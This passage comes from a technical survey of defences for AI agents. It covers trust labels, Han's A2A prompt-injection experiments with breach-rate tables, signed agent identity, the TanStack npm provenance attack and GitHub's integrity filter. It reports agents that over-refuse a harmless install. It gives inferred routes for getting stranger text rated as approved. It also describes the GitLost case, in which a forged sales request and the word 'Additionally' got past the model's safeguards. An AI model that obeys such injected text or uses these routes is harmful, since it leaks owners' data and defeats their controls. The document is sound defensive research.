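*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a defence for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, and presents one part of it as the answer to the impersonation of Chris. The agent's software wraps every incoming message in an envelope that gives the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the routing. The software marks display names, quoted messages and tool output as untrusted. The model is told to trust only the envelope about a message's origin and authority, and to ignore anything in a user's text that looks like metadata.

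The envelope is an improvement because the software fills it in and the sender can't. But the correct ID in an envelope only helps if the agent has its owner's ID on record. Maiti calls the envelope "cryptographically structured" without describing a signature, and a signature would help little if the model receives the envelope as text and can't verify it. The model still has to find the real envelope, ignore imitations and act accordingly. Maiti reports that the labels reduced compliance with injected instructions in testing, but gives no figures and doesn't describe a repeat of the Discord attack.

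Maiti calls this layer the most brittle of the system's four, because it depends on the model following instructions. The other three, which don't depend on that, confine the agent's programs to a sandbox, keep passwords and keys out of its reach, and restrict which outside servers it can contact. If someone posing as Chris did fool the model, the restriction on servers should still stop it from emailing all its contacts.

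### Trust labels on messages between agents

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested how well such labels work against one attack, using messages sent over A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that lets one agent give another a task. An attacking agent asked a target to install a tool that would let the attacker run commands, and then to use it. A decoy file stood in for the target's secrets.

Han varied the label that the target's own software put in front of the message, and whether the attacker began the message with a forged line claiming that it came directly from the user. A weak label said only that the message had arrived over A2A. A strong label said that the message came from another agent and was untrusted, and that the target shouldn't follow instructions embedded in it or disclose secrets. The target's standing instructions repeated the warning.

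Han tested three agent programs, Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with the same five Chinese models. Each of the 15 pairings ran 20 times under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. Han counted a breach whenever the model carried out at least part of the request. Breaches occurred in 49.2% of all runs. The contents of the decoy file reached the attacker in 28.3% of all runs, because the programs' own permission rules stopped many of the other breaches before that point.

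Each figure in the following table is the breach rate over 100 runs. Han measured the rates without a label separately, for the two programs that don't come with an A2A label:

| Program | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | – | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

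Without a forged line, the strong label clearly lowered the breach rate in all three programs. Adding the forged line undid much of this improvement in Claude Code and Hermes but made no significant difference in OpenClaw. Across the three programs, it raised the breach rate under the strong label from 25% to about 42%. That is still below the 61% for a weak label with no forged line, so the strong label was worth having even against an attacker who lied about the origin.

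The choice of model mattered at least as much as the label. These rates pool the three programs, with 60 runs behind each figure:

| Model | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 33.3% | 35.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20.0% | 38.3% | 0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7% | 96.7% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
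| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 95.0% | 93.3% | 61.7% | 95.0% |

Results differed widely between pairings, which the averages don't show. In Claude Code with the strong label, DeepSeek's breach rate rose from 10% to 85% when the attacker added the forged line. In OpenClaw, the same line slightly lowered the rate. These numbers are rough, with only 20 runs per pairing, but a developer can't test a label in one program and assume it will work in another.

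The agent's memory could affect its behavior more than the label did. In another 320 runs with DeepSeek, Han gave the agent a record of how it had handled a similar request before. The breach rate was 6.2% when the record showed that the agent had refused and 81.2% when it showed that the agent had complied, compared with 40% for the same set-ups without a record. Han wrote these records directly, so the runs don't show whether an attacker could plant one.

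Strong labels also stopped some agents from carrying out harmless requests. Han asked the agents over the same channel to install a harmless calculator. In OpenClaw, all three models in this test did so every time, with or without the strong label. In Claude Code, the label reduced GLM's successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none, and DeepSeek's from 19 to 3. GLM's perfect record against the attack therefore means less in Claude Code, where it also refused to install the calculator, than in OpenClaw, where it refused only the attack.

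The sizes of these effects warrant caution because Han tested one attack and one forged line, the attacker never adapted to the defence, and the runs with and without labels took place on different days. When Han compared no label with a weak label within a single day, the weak label still did better, but by a smaller margin that wasn't statistically significant. Models also don't always accept a forged claim of authority. An agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags and similar tricks.

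Han concludes that a statement of origin is part of a message's content and can't prove where the message came from. The statement would count as evidence only if the system authenticated the sender outside the text and bound the result to the message. Han didn't test a system that does this.

The attacker in these experiments had authenticated with a valid credential for the A2A connection, so the receiving software could tell that the message came from another agent, even when its first line was forged. But the software passed this information to the model only as advice. A rule in code preventing A2A messages from installing tools would have stopped the attack in every pairing, with or without the forged line. It would also have blocked the calculator, so a project that lets some agents install tools for others would need a list of those agents and what each may do.

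### Signing an agent's identity

Such a list requires a reliable way to identify agents, including those that belong to other companies. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for agents that visit websites. With each request, the agent would send headers that state which system it is, whom it represents and its purpose, chosen from a short list such as personal use, search or training. In a scheme modelled on DKIM, a signature would accompany the identity header, and websites would check that signature against a public registry of keys.

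The proposal is untested, and Bandara and colleagues say that signing would make impersonation harder than editing a header but wouldn't prevent all of it. The signature would also have to cover the specific request and the time it was made. Otherwise a website that received a signed header could copy it and visit other sites under the agent's name, much as the phisher reused Google's alert.

The stated intention is harder to check. In the proposed scheme, a personal assistant would read pages for free up to a limit, while a company collecting training data would need a licence. That company has a reason to declare "personal use", and if it holds a registered key, it can sign that false claim as easily as a true one. A website that later notices thousands of "personal" requests in an hour could at least show whose key signed them and block that operator.

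## Valid build records on malicious packages: TanStack, May 2026

In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious package versions with valid build records from the release workflow of TanStack, a widely used collection of libraries for building websites. A build record is a signed statement of which repository and workflow built a package. Many npm packages come with one, under a signing scheme much like the one Bandara and colleagues propose for agents. An attacker can't get a record by filling in a form or buying accounts, so an agent that installs packages might treat it as the best metadata available.

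### What a build record contains

Engineers call such a record build provenance. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) presents it as a verifiable link from a package to its source repository and build instructions. In simplified form, the record for one of the malicious versions looked like this:

```
package:     @tanstack/history 1.161.9
file hash:   (SHA-512 hash of the package file)
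builder:     github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted
repository:  TanStack/router
workflow:    release.yml
source ref:  refs/heads/main
```

The source ref is the branch or tag on which the workflow ran. The full record also identifies the commit and the individual run, and includes GitHub's permanent numeric IDs for the repository and its owner. The hash prevents anyone from attaching the record to a different file.

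npm uses Sigstore, a free signing service, to sign these records without a long-lived key:

1. The workflow requests a short-lived identity token, in which GitHub certifies the repository, workflow and source ref.
2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio verifies the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow for about ten minutes.
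4. The software signs the record, discards the private key and enters the signature in a public log, so that anyone can later confirm that it dates from those ten minutes.

Maintainers have no signing key that a thief could copy from a laptop, but anyone who obtains a workflow's identity token while it is valid can impersonate the workflow.

In a method called trusted publishing, the same kind of token also replaces npm's long-lived publishing tokens, such as the one used against Cline. A maintainer registers a repository, a workflow's filename and optionally an environment (a named group of deployment settings), as GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains. npm then accepts releases from a workflow whose token matches these details. According to npm's documentation, npm also generates provenance automatically if both the package and its repository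 are public, although maintainers can switch this off.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading how well a build system protects what it produces. At Build Level 1, provenance exists but may be unsigned. Level 2 requires a hosted platform that runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing secrets. None of these levels certifies that the source code is safe.

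### From an outside pull request to a release

TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) traces the attack to a fork created on 10 May and renamed so that searches for forks wouldn't find it. The attacker added a commit that falsely named Claude as its author and contained a script of about 30,000 lines, then opened a pull request the next morning. GitHub wouldn't run the project's ordinary test workflow without a maintainer's approval, which nobody gave. But a second workflow, which measured package sizes, used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which doesn't require that approval. This workflow built the fork's code and so ran the attacker's script.

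The developer who wrote this workflow had seen the danger and given the job read-only access to the repository. That setting didn't restrict writes to the cache, because GitHub's caching component writes with a separate internal token. The script could therefore store altered files under the key that the release workflow would look up. As at Cline, the key didn't depend on the contents of the cached files.

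At 11:31 UTC the attacker replaced the contents of the pull request with the current main branch, closed the pull request and deleted its branch. A maintainer who looked at the pull request afterwards would have seen no changed files.

That evening a maintainer merged two harmless pull requests from other people, and each merge started the release workflow. The workflow restored the altered files and ran them. The attacker's code read the identity token from the memory of GitHub's build machine and used it to publish directly to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, it published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

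The attacker didn't steal an npm token or need a maintainer's password, and Linsley found no evidence that the attacker had stolen npm credentials some other way. An outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50, half an hour after the first release. But npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package version that other packages depend on, so TanStack could only mark the malicious versions as deprecated and ask npm to remove them.

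Anyone who installed one of these versions also ran a program that collected credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. The attack affected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, according to SLSA's analysis. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems.

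### The response to Shai-Hulud became a target

The attack is part of the Shai-Hulud series. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the first worm, in September 2025, compromised 195 packages and published over 500 malicious versions. In response, GitHub planned to shorten token lifetimes and expand the use of trusted publishing. After the second wave, GitHub revoked the long-lived tokens, and developers, including the one who writes philna.sh (2026), had to change how they published.

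According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket dates the next campaign, "Mini Shai-Hulud", to 29 April 2026. It hit npm packages related to the software company SAP before it reached TanStack. Socket suspects that a group called TeamPCP is behind the campaign.

Trusted publishing removed the long-lived token that earlier attackers had stolen. At TanStack, it also let any code running inside the release job publish packages, and no person had to approve each release. Linsley lists this lack of review among the lessons of the attack.

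### What the records proved

GitHub, Sigstore and npm had all worked as designed, so every line of the malicious versions' records was true:

| Part of the record | What it correctly showed | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Somebody had used the release workflow's identity | A maintainer had approved the release |
| File hash | The record belonged to this exact file | The file was harmless |
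| Builder | The job ran on a machine hosted by GitHub | Outsiders couldn't influence the job |
| Repository | The job ran for TanStack/router | All the code in the package came from that repository |
| Workflow | `release.yml` was running | Its publishing step had produced the package |
| Source ref | The run started from the main branch | The package matched the code in that branch |

The last inference is the easiest to make. The main branch stayed clean because nobody had merged the attacker's pull request. The malicious code entered through the cache, which isn't covered by the build record, so a person who read every line of the main branch would not have found it.

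The malicious versions also listed a misleading dependency, a commit whose address began with `tanstack/router` but which existed only in a fork. This misused GitHub's shared storage in the same way as the forged Rauch commit.

### Was it "Build Level 3"?

Several reports described the packages as having valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA's analysis agrees that the attestations were valid but puts npm's provenance at Level 2. Three requirements of Level 3 are relevant here:

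- One build must not be able to insert false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the signing key.
- A build must not be able to alter the environment of a later build.

The attacker did the first and third through the cache, and effectively did the second by taking the identity token. SLSA's maintainers have an interest in saying that their highest build level didn't fail, but the requirements support that claim, so "valid Level 2 provenance" is the correct description.

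Level 2 provenance is still useful because an attacker who uploads an impostor package can't obtain a record from the real project's repository without getting code to run there. Projects on GitHub usually reach Level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing their own. This moves trust from the project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. A shared workflow might not have protected TanStack, since it would have loaded the same altered files if it restored the same cache.

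According to SLSA's analysis, a user-side policy that requires the expected builder would have accepted all 84 versions, because the builder, repository and workflow were the real ones. SLSA's newer Source Track adds evidence about the source code, such as whether a change was reviewed. This evidence helps when an attacker gets malicious code merged, but TanStack's main branch would have passed such a check.

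Both runs that published malicious versions ended in failure, which would have exposed the problem, but standard tools for verifying provenance don't check a run's outcome. A program that does check it has to wait for the run to finish. The first malicious versions appeared at 19:20:39 and the run failed eight seconds later, so an immediate check would have found it still in progress.

The check worked only because the malware broke TanStack's tests, which Linsley counts as luck. In independent rebuilding, a second party builds the package from the same source on its own machines, without TanStack's cache. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same file, any difference between the two files reveals the tampering, even if the malware breaks no tests. Many builds aren't reproducible, though, and the second build costs money.

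### The right filename on the wrong branch

Some later attacks were easier to detect from the provenance. In one campaign, the attacker could already push branches to the victims' repositories. According to *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, the attacker created a randomly named branch and added a workflow with the same filename as the project's real release workflow. This avoided the main branch, where protection rules might have caught the change.

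GitHub issued a token with the correct repository and filename, and npm accepted the token because npm's default settings didn't require a particular branch. The resulting record correctly listed the throwaway branch as its source ref. A user who checked only for a valid signature would have missed the branch, but a program that expected `refs/heads/main` would have rejected the package. Maintainers can prevent such releases by registering an environment that GitHub restricts to the main branch.

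Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* describes a campaign by other attackers, which spread mostly through stolen npm tokens and affected at least 384 packages. Its later releases typically had no provenance. Missing provenance is a strong warning sign if a package's earlier versions had it. Otherwise it means little, since npm doesn't generate provenance for packages from private repositories.

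Malware with valid provenance is no longer unusual. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with a valid provenance record.

### When somebody else takes the repository's name

In the TanStack attack, npm correctly identified the workflow. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that could make npm accept a different repository. The company found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, which together had over a million downloads a month.

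When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm stored the repository's name, such as `ana/parser`. GitHub's identity tokens also contain permanent numeric IDs for the repository and its owner. But npm relied on the name until the repository had published its first version, according to Bloom researcher Golan Myers, quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

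Suppose Ana registers a workflow in `ana/parser` as a trusted publisher for her npm package but never releases anything from it. She later changes her GitHub username, and a stranger takes the old one, creates a repository called `parser` and adds a workflow with the filename Ana registered. GitHub correctly certifies that the workflow belongs to `ana/parser`, so npm lets it publish Ana's package.

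*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories. The malicious release also gets valid provenance, which names the stranger's repository. A check that compares names could accept the release, but one that compares permanent IDs would reject it. GitHub blocks the reuse of some names, including those of repositories cloned more than 100 times in the week before the owner's account was renamed or deleted. Bloom says it counted only packages whose repository names were available.

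Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a remedy on 2 October. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless somebody publishes successfully with it, and the first publication binds it to the repository's permanent identity. Somebody who takes over a repository's name can no longer inherit an old, unused configuration. Myers said nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

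Bloom argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so much software. It estimates from data on dozens of organisations that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages. Bloom has a commercial reason to stress these figures, and the blocked package wasn't necessarily malicious. Still, a person is unlikely to read the provenance of 350 packages a month, so code has to check it.

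### What GitHub and npm changed

In July, Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, listed the changes GitHub had made over the preceding months. Four of them affect different steps of the TanStack attack:

| Step in the attack | Change in 2026 | Would it have stopped this step? |
|---|---|---|
| An outside pull request runs code in a privileged workflow | `actions/checkout` refuses to fetch a fork's code (June) | Only if TanStack had upgraded |
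| That code alters the shared cache | Runs that outsiders can start get read-only access to it (June) | Yes |
| A stolen identity token publishes to npm | A maintainer can require approval of each release (May) | Yes, if TanStack had switched it on and refused approval |
| npm runs the malware during installation | npm 12 blocks dependencies fetched directly from Git and turns off install scripts (July) | Yes, unless the user had allowed them |

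The cache change is the most useful one for projects that don't follow security news. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), it applies automatically when people without write access can start a workflow that uses the main branch's cache. The checkout change is less reliable. GitHub planned to extend it to older versions in July, but not for projects that had pinned checkout to an exact version. TanStack's workflow was pinned to version 6.0.2, so it would have stayed vulnerable.

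npm's approval feature, called staged publishing, holds a new release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reported the feature's release less than two weeks after the TanStack attack. The feature adds the human approval that many readers wrongly infer from provenance. A maintainer can still approve a release carelessly, but 84 unexpected versions would have been hard to miss.

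The change to Git dependencies matters because they could run code even when a user had disabled install scripts, as GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned in February. GitHub added an option to refuse them at the time but left it off by default. npm 12 reversed that default, and *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) dates its general release to 8 July. The new version still can't stop malicious code that runs when a program uses the package rather than when npm installs it.

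In September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can approve a staged release only after a malware scan. It also announced that one package can have several trusted workflows, so a check may now need a list of expected values instead of a single value. In October, npm began rejecting publishing tokens from workflows started by issue comments, as it already did for `pull_request_target`. The October change wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, because the stolen token came from a run that a maintainer's merge had started.

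### What a waiting period adds

Since July, Dependabot has waited at least three days after a release before proposing an ordinary update. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports this delay with a review of 21 well-known attacks from 2018 to 2026. Waiting could have kept most of them from reaching users. For example, attackers compromised the popular packages chalk and debug in September 2025, and npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours.

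An agent can usually follow such a rule without stopping work, by installing the newest version that is at least three days old. On 11 May this would have given it a clean TanStack release. The rule has to cover every dependency, and the three days have to count from npm's own publication time, because an attacker can choose the date on a commit.

Waiting to install new releases would protect people less if everyone did it, because victims discover some attacks. But it would still help, because researchers and automated scanners examine new releases without using them in their own projects. Outside researchers identified the TanStack malware within half an hour. Waiting also gives npm time to remove a malicious version once it is found.

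Waiting to install a release is risky when it fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, so Dependabot proposes security updates immediately. An agent can make the same exception if it relies on an entry in a security advisory database. It shouldn't rely on the release notes, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" there.

### A rule for an agent that installs packages

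If the project has already reviewed an exact version, the agent needs only to confirm that the file's hash matches the one on record. For a new version, code outside the model should check the following before installation:

1. The provenance has a valid signature and matches the package's name, version and file hash. If earlier versions had provenance and this one doesn't, the agent stops.
2. The repository's permanent ID, the workflow, the source ref and the builder match values that the project recorded earlier.
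3. The run that produced the package finished successfully. A missing result counts as a failure.
4. The version is at least three days old, unless an advisory database lists it as a security fix.

The expected values can't come from the new package itself, because the publisher writes the repository link in its description. Somebody has to record the values when the project first adopts the package and review any later change, such as a move to a new repository. If a package has never had provenance, the first two checks help little, and the project has to rely on review and the wait.

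Applied to the attacks in this series and to some harder cases, the rule gives these results:

| Attack | First check that stops it |
|---|---|
| A stolen npm token, with no provenance on the new version | Valid provenance |
| A stranger takes over an abandoned repository name | Permanent repository ID |
| A copied workflow filename on a throwaway branch | Source ref |
| The TanStack attack | Outcome of the run |
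| The same attack, but without breaking the tests | The wait, if somebody notices within three days |
| A backdoor that stays hidden for months | None |

Attackers who know the rule will aim for the cases in the last two rows. Jia Tan's backdoor in XZ Utils went unnoticed for about a month, and a trusted maintainer can add malicious code that passes every provenance check. An agent should therefore install and test new packages in an isolated environment without credentials. The TanStack malware searched the machine where npm installed it for cloud passwords, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, and would have found none in such an environment.

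## GitHub's integrity filter: trust levels computed from metadata

GitHub's integrity filter uses metadata to remove untrusted issues, comments and pull requests before the model can read them. A check on package installation comes later, after the agent has read whatever persuaded it to install the package.

The filter is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which maintainers describe a task in plain English and GitHub runs an AI agent to do it. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the system left public preview on 28 October.

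The agent reaches GitHub through a gateway, a separate program that fetches data on its behalf. When the agent requests a list of issues, the gateway computes a trust level for each one, removes and logs those below the workflow's minimum, and passes on the rest. Ordinary code makes this decision, so the model never receives the removed issues and can't follow instructions in them. The warning labels that Han tested left the decision to the model, and a forged first line often weakened them.

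### The five levels

GitHub's reference page for the filter defines these levels, from most to least trusted:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from the project's own branches; everything in a private repository; items by recognised bots and by users on a trusted list |
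| Unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Items by people with no association with the repository, or who are new to GitHub |
| Blocked | Items by users on a block list |

A maintainer can set the minimum to any level except "blocked". If the minimum is "approved", the agent receives approved and merged items. By default, public repositories use "approved", and private and internal repositories have no filter. GitHub recommends "approved" or "merged" for agents that change code, "unapproved" for sorting community issues, and "none" only for jobs that need every item, such as spam detection.

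An item's trust level depends mostly on its author association, so a member of the organisation with no access to the repository can still write text that is labelled "approved". This matters less than it would in a check that guards a release, because the filter controls only what the agent reads. But the label "approved" is misleading, since usually nobody has approved the text itself.

### Reading and writing as set comparisons

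The filter applies an older security model called decentralised information flow control. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, explains the model. Every item and every agent has two sets of tags. Secrecy tags record which restricted sources the data came from, and integrity tags record how far it can be trusted. Two rules compare the sets:

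| | Secrecy tags | Integrity tags |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads an item | The agent must have all the item's tags | The item must have all the tags the agent requires |
| Agent writes to an item | The item must have all the agent's tags | The agent must have all the item's tags |

Because the trust levels are cumulative, they can be written as nested sets:

```
none         {none}
unapproved   {none, unapproved}
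approved     {none, unapproved, approved}
merged       {none, unapproved, approved, merged}
```

An agent whose minimum is "approved" can read only items that have all three tags in the third line. A stranger's issue has only the tag "none", so the gateway removes it. A merged pull request has all three tags and one more, so it passes. The check also applies to writing. An agent that accepts unapproved text has only the first two tags, so it may not write to an approved item. Otherwise a stranger's text could become trusted by passing through an agent.

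The secrecy rules work the other way round. Data from a private repository has that repository's tag, and an agent needs the same tag to read it. A public issue doesn't have the tag, so the agent isn't allowed to write there after reading the private data.

GitHub divides the work between two pieces of software. A *guard*, written specifically for GitHub, reads the author association, the merge status and other metadata, then assigns the tags. A *reference monitor* compares the sets by rules that don't depend on what any tag means. To add another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, GitHub would write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged.

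This makes the monitor simple enough to get right, but comparing tags correctly doesn't fix a wrong tag. If the guard made a mistake like the Claude Code Action's trust in any name ending in "[bot]", the monitor would enforce the wrong tag.

### Lists, labels and reactions

Maintainers can adjust the level of particular items. The reference page describes a base level, which comes from the author association, the merge status and whether the repository is private. The gateway then applies the first of these rules that fits:

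1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, its level is at least "approved".
4. If the item has an approval label, its level is at least "approved".
5. Otherwise it keeps its base level.

The project chooses which labels count as approval or refusal. For four items in a public repository with the default minimum, the rules give these results:

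| Item | Base level | Rule that applies | Final level | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue | None | 5 | None | No |
| The same issue with an approval label | None | 4 | Approved | Yes |
| The same issue with a refusal label as well | None | 2 | None | No |
| A stranger's merged pull request | Merged | 5 | Merged | Yes |

A project can also let reactions change an item's trust level. Once this is switched on, a thumbs-up or heart raises the item to "approved" by default, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". A reaction counts only if it comes from the account of an owner, member or collaborator. Reactions are useful for comments, which can't have labels of their own.

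According to GitHub Next, the gateway applies approval labels, then endorsing reactions, then disapproving reactions, and finally the block list. A thumbs-down therefore overrides both a thumbs-up and an approval label, and nothing overrides the block list. GitHub Next's account doesn't mention refusal labels, and the reference page's list of rules doesn't mention reactions, so it is unclear whether a thumbs-up can restore an issue with a refusal label. A maintainer who wants to keep such an issue hidden could also add a thumbs-down.

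### What an outsider must do to reach each level

Most of the following routes are inferences from GitHub's documented rules rather than demonstrated attacks:

| Level reached | What the outsider needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | One accepted change | Documented |
| Unapproved | Perhaps only a first pull request | Inferred |
| Approved | An approval label from someone with the triage role | Inferred |
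| Approved | An approval label from a form or another automation | Inferred |
| Approved | A recognised bot that repeats the outsider's text | Inferred |
| Approved | The abandoned username of a trusted user | Inferred |
| Approved | A maintainer's account | Documented |
| Approved | Any account that can post in a private repository | Documented |
| Merged | One merged pull request, with a description edited later | Inferred |

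Reaching "unapproved" takes little effort. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, describes contributors as people who have had a pull request merged. "First-time contributor" may take even less effort, because GitHub's general definitions use it for someone who hasn't yet committed to the repository. A first pull request might therefore qualify before anybody accepts it.

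#### Labels that nobody meant as approval

GitHub Next describes approval labels as added by a maintainer, but the documented rule requires only that the label be present. GitHub checks who added a reaction but describes no such check for labels. Someone with the triage role could therefore apply an approval label and let the agent see a stranger's issue. An issue form could do the same if one of its preset labels were also an approval label.

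Another agent is a more likely source of mistakes. GitHub's guide recommends a triage agent called Repo Assist, which reads issues at the "unapproved" level and labels them before coding agents act on them. GitHub Next's sample settings include "triaged" as an approval label. If a project used that setting and let its triage agent apply the label, a contributor could write an issue that causes the agent to apply it. The coding agent would then treat the issue as approved.

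The writing rule might not prevent a triage agent from raising an issue's integrity level by applying the approval label. The issue still has low integrity when the agent labels it, so the comparison permits the write, and the label raises the issue's level only afterwards. A project should let only people apply its approval label.

As with "safe to test", an approval label stays in place if the author changes the text after the maintainer has read it. GitHub's rules don't mention a cutoff for edits. A thumbs-up on a comment has the same problem.

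#### Trusted names with somebody else's text

GitHub's guide lists `github-actions`, the account workflows normally post through, among the recognised bots. If a workflow copies a customer's bug report into a new issue, or a triage agent quotes a stranger in a comment, the guard could therefore rate the copied text as approved.

The trusted and blocked lists contain usernames rather than permanent account IDs, so a stranger who claims a trusted contractor's old username could inherit the contractor's trust. A blocked user could evade the block by changing their username or opening another account.

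The lists also have a documented gap, which affects steps that a project runs before the agent starts, for example to collect recent issues in a file. When these steps fetch content through GitHub's command-line tool, GitHub filters it only by the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, and ignores the blocked and trusted users and both kinds of label. GitHub's own example of a blocked user is a compromised account. If that account belongs to a collaborator, its comments would still pass this earlier filter as approved, and the agent would read them if it opened a file where the step had saved them.

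A workflow can also put the text of the triggering issue directly into the agent's instructions. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, GitHub cleans this text by disabling mentions, converting HTML tags and removing links to domains that the project hasn't permitted. These steps don't establish who wrote the text. The integrity filter examines what the agent fetches, so protection against inserted text probably depends on a separate check of who may start the run.

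#### Merged code and its description

A merged commit deserves more trust than a comment because its hash fixes its content and a maintainer had the chance to review it. But the title and description of the pull request that proposed it aren't part of the code, and GitHub lets the author edit them after the merge. A stranger could get a spelling correction accepted and later add instructions for an agent to the description. Under the documented rule, the pull request would still have the highest trust level.

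GitHub Next writes that an agent whose minimum trust level is "merged" sees only content that has passed review and reached the default branch. That is true of the code, but the pull request's current description may never have been on that branch or seen by a reviewer. A stricter guard could give merged status only to the commits and base the description's trust level on its author.

#### Accounts the filter already trusts

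GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter can't detect a compromised maintainer account, whose comments remain approved. An attacker with a maintainer's account can often change the code directly, without persuading an agent. The filter matters more when the stolen account belongs to a member or collaborator who can't change the code, because the agent may be able to propose changes that this person couldn't make.

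In a private repository, every item starts at "approved", so setting the minimum to "approved" removes only items that somebody has blocked, refused or marked down. This default makes sense if everyone with access is trustworthy, but it also applies to items from temporary contractors and from any program that copies customers' messages into the repository.

### Limits on what the agent can write

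Because the filter can let hostile text through, GitHub also restricts the agent's output. The agent normally has read-only access. To post a comment or open a pull request, it has to submit a request, which GitHub stores until the agent has finished. Code then checks whether the workflow permits this type of action. It also limits the number of actions and removes secrets from the text. GitHub's *Under the hood* gives the example of a workflow that may open at most three pull requests per run.

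A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and if it finds none, separate jobs with narrow permissions carry out the requests. According to Rojas, a project can also require a person to review the requests before those jobs run.

These limits apply no matter who wrote the text that influenced the agent. If an attacker gets an approval label onto an issue but the workflow permits only comments, the agent still can't open a pull request. The limits don't show whether the agent chose a permitted comment for a good reason, but the filter reduces the number of people who can influence that choice. The second agent is the weakest part of the arrangement because it is also a model reading text that an attacker may have shaped.

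The protection also has to cover the whole workflow, but InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a maintainer gives a custom job permission to change code and passes it the agent's answer, that job needs its own checks.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack in which an ordinary comment leaked private data. According to Levi's *GitLost*, the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

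Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the readme files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. The model's safeguards had blocked some versions of the request, but the researchers got past them by adding the word "Additionally".

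The tested workflow had unusually broad access. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow can read other private repositories only if a maintainer gives it a personal access token. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) therefore calls the agent misconfigured, and adds that Noma tested it on its own repositories. Levi, quoted in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, blames a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered private repositories, and its input, which came from a public one.

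Levi's list of the workflow's settings doesn't mention the integrity filter, so the test doesn't show whether the default minimum would have stopped the attack. That minimum should remove a stranger's issue from anything the agent fetches. But a maintainer could easily add an approval label to a plausible sales request, and the agent would then read it. The limits on output wouldn't have helped much either, because the workflow had permission to comment and a readme contains no password for a scanner to find.

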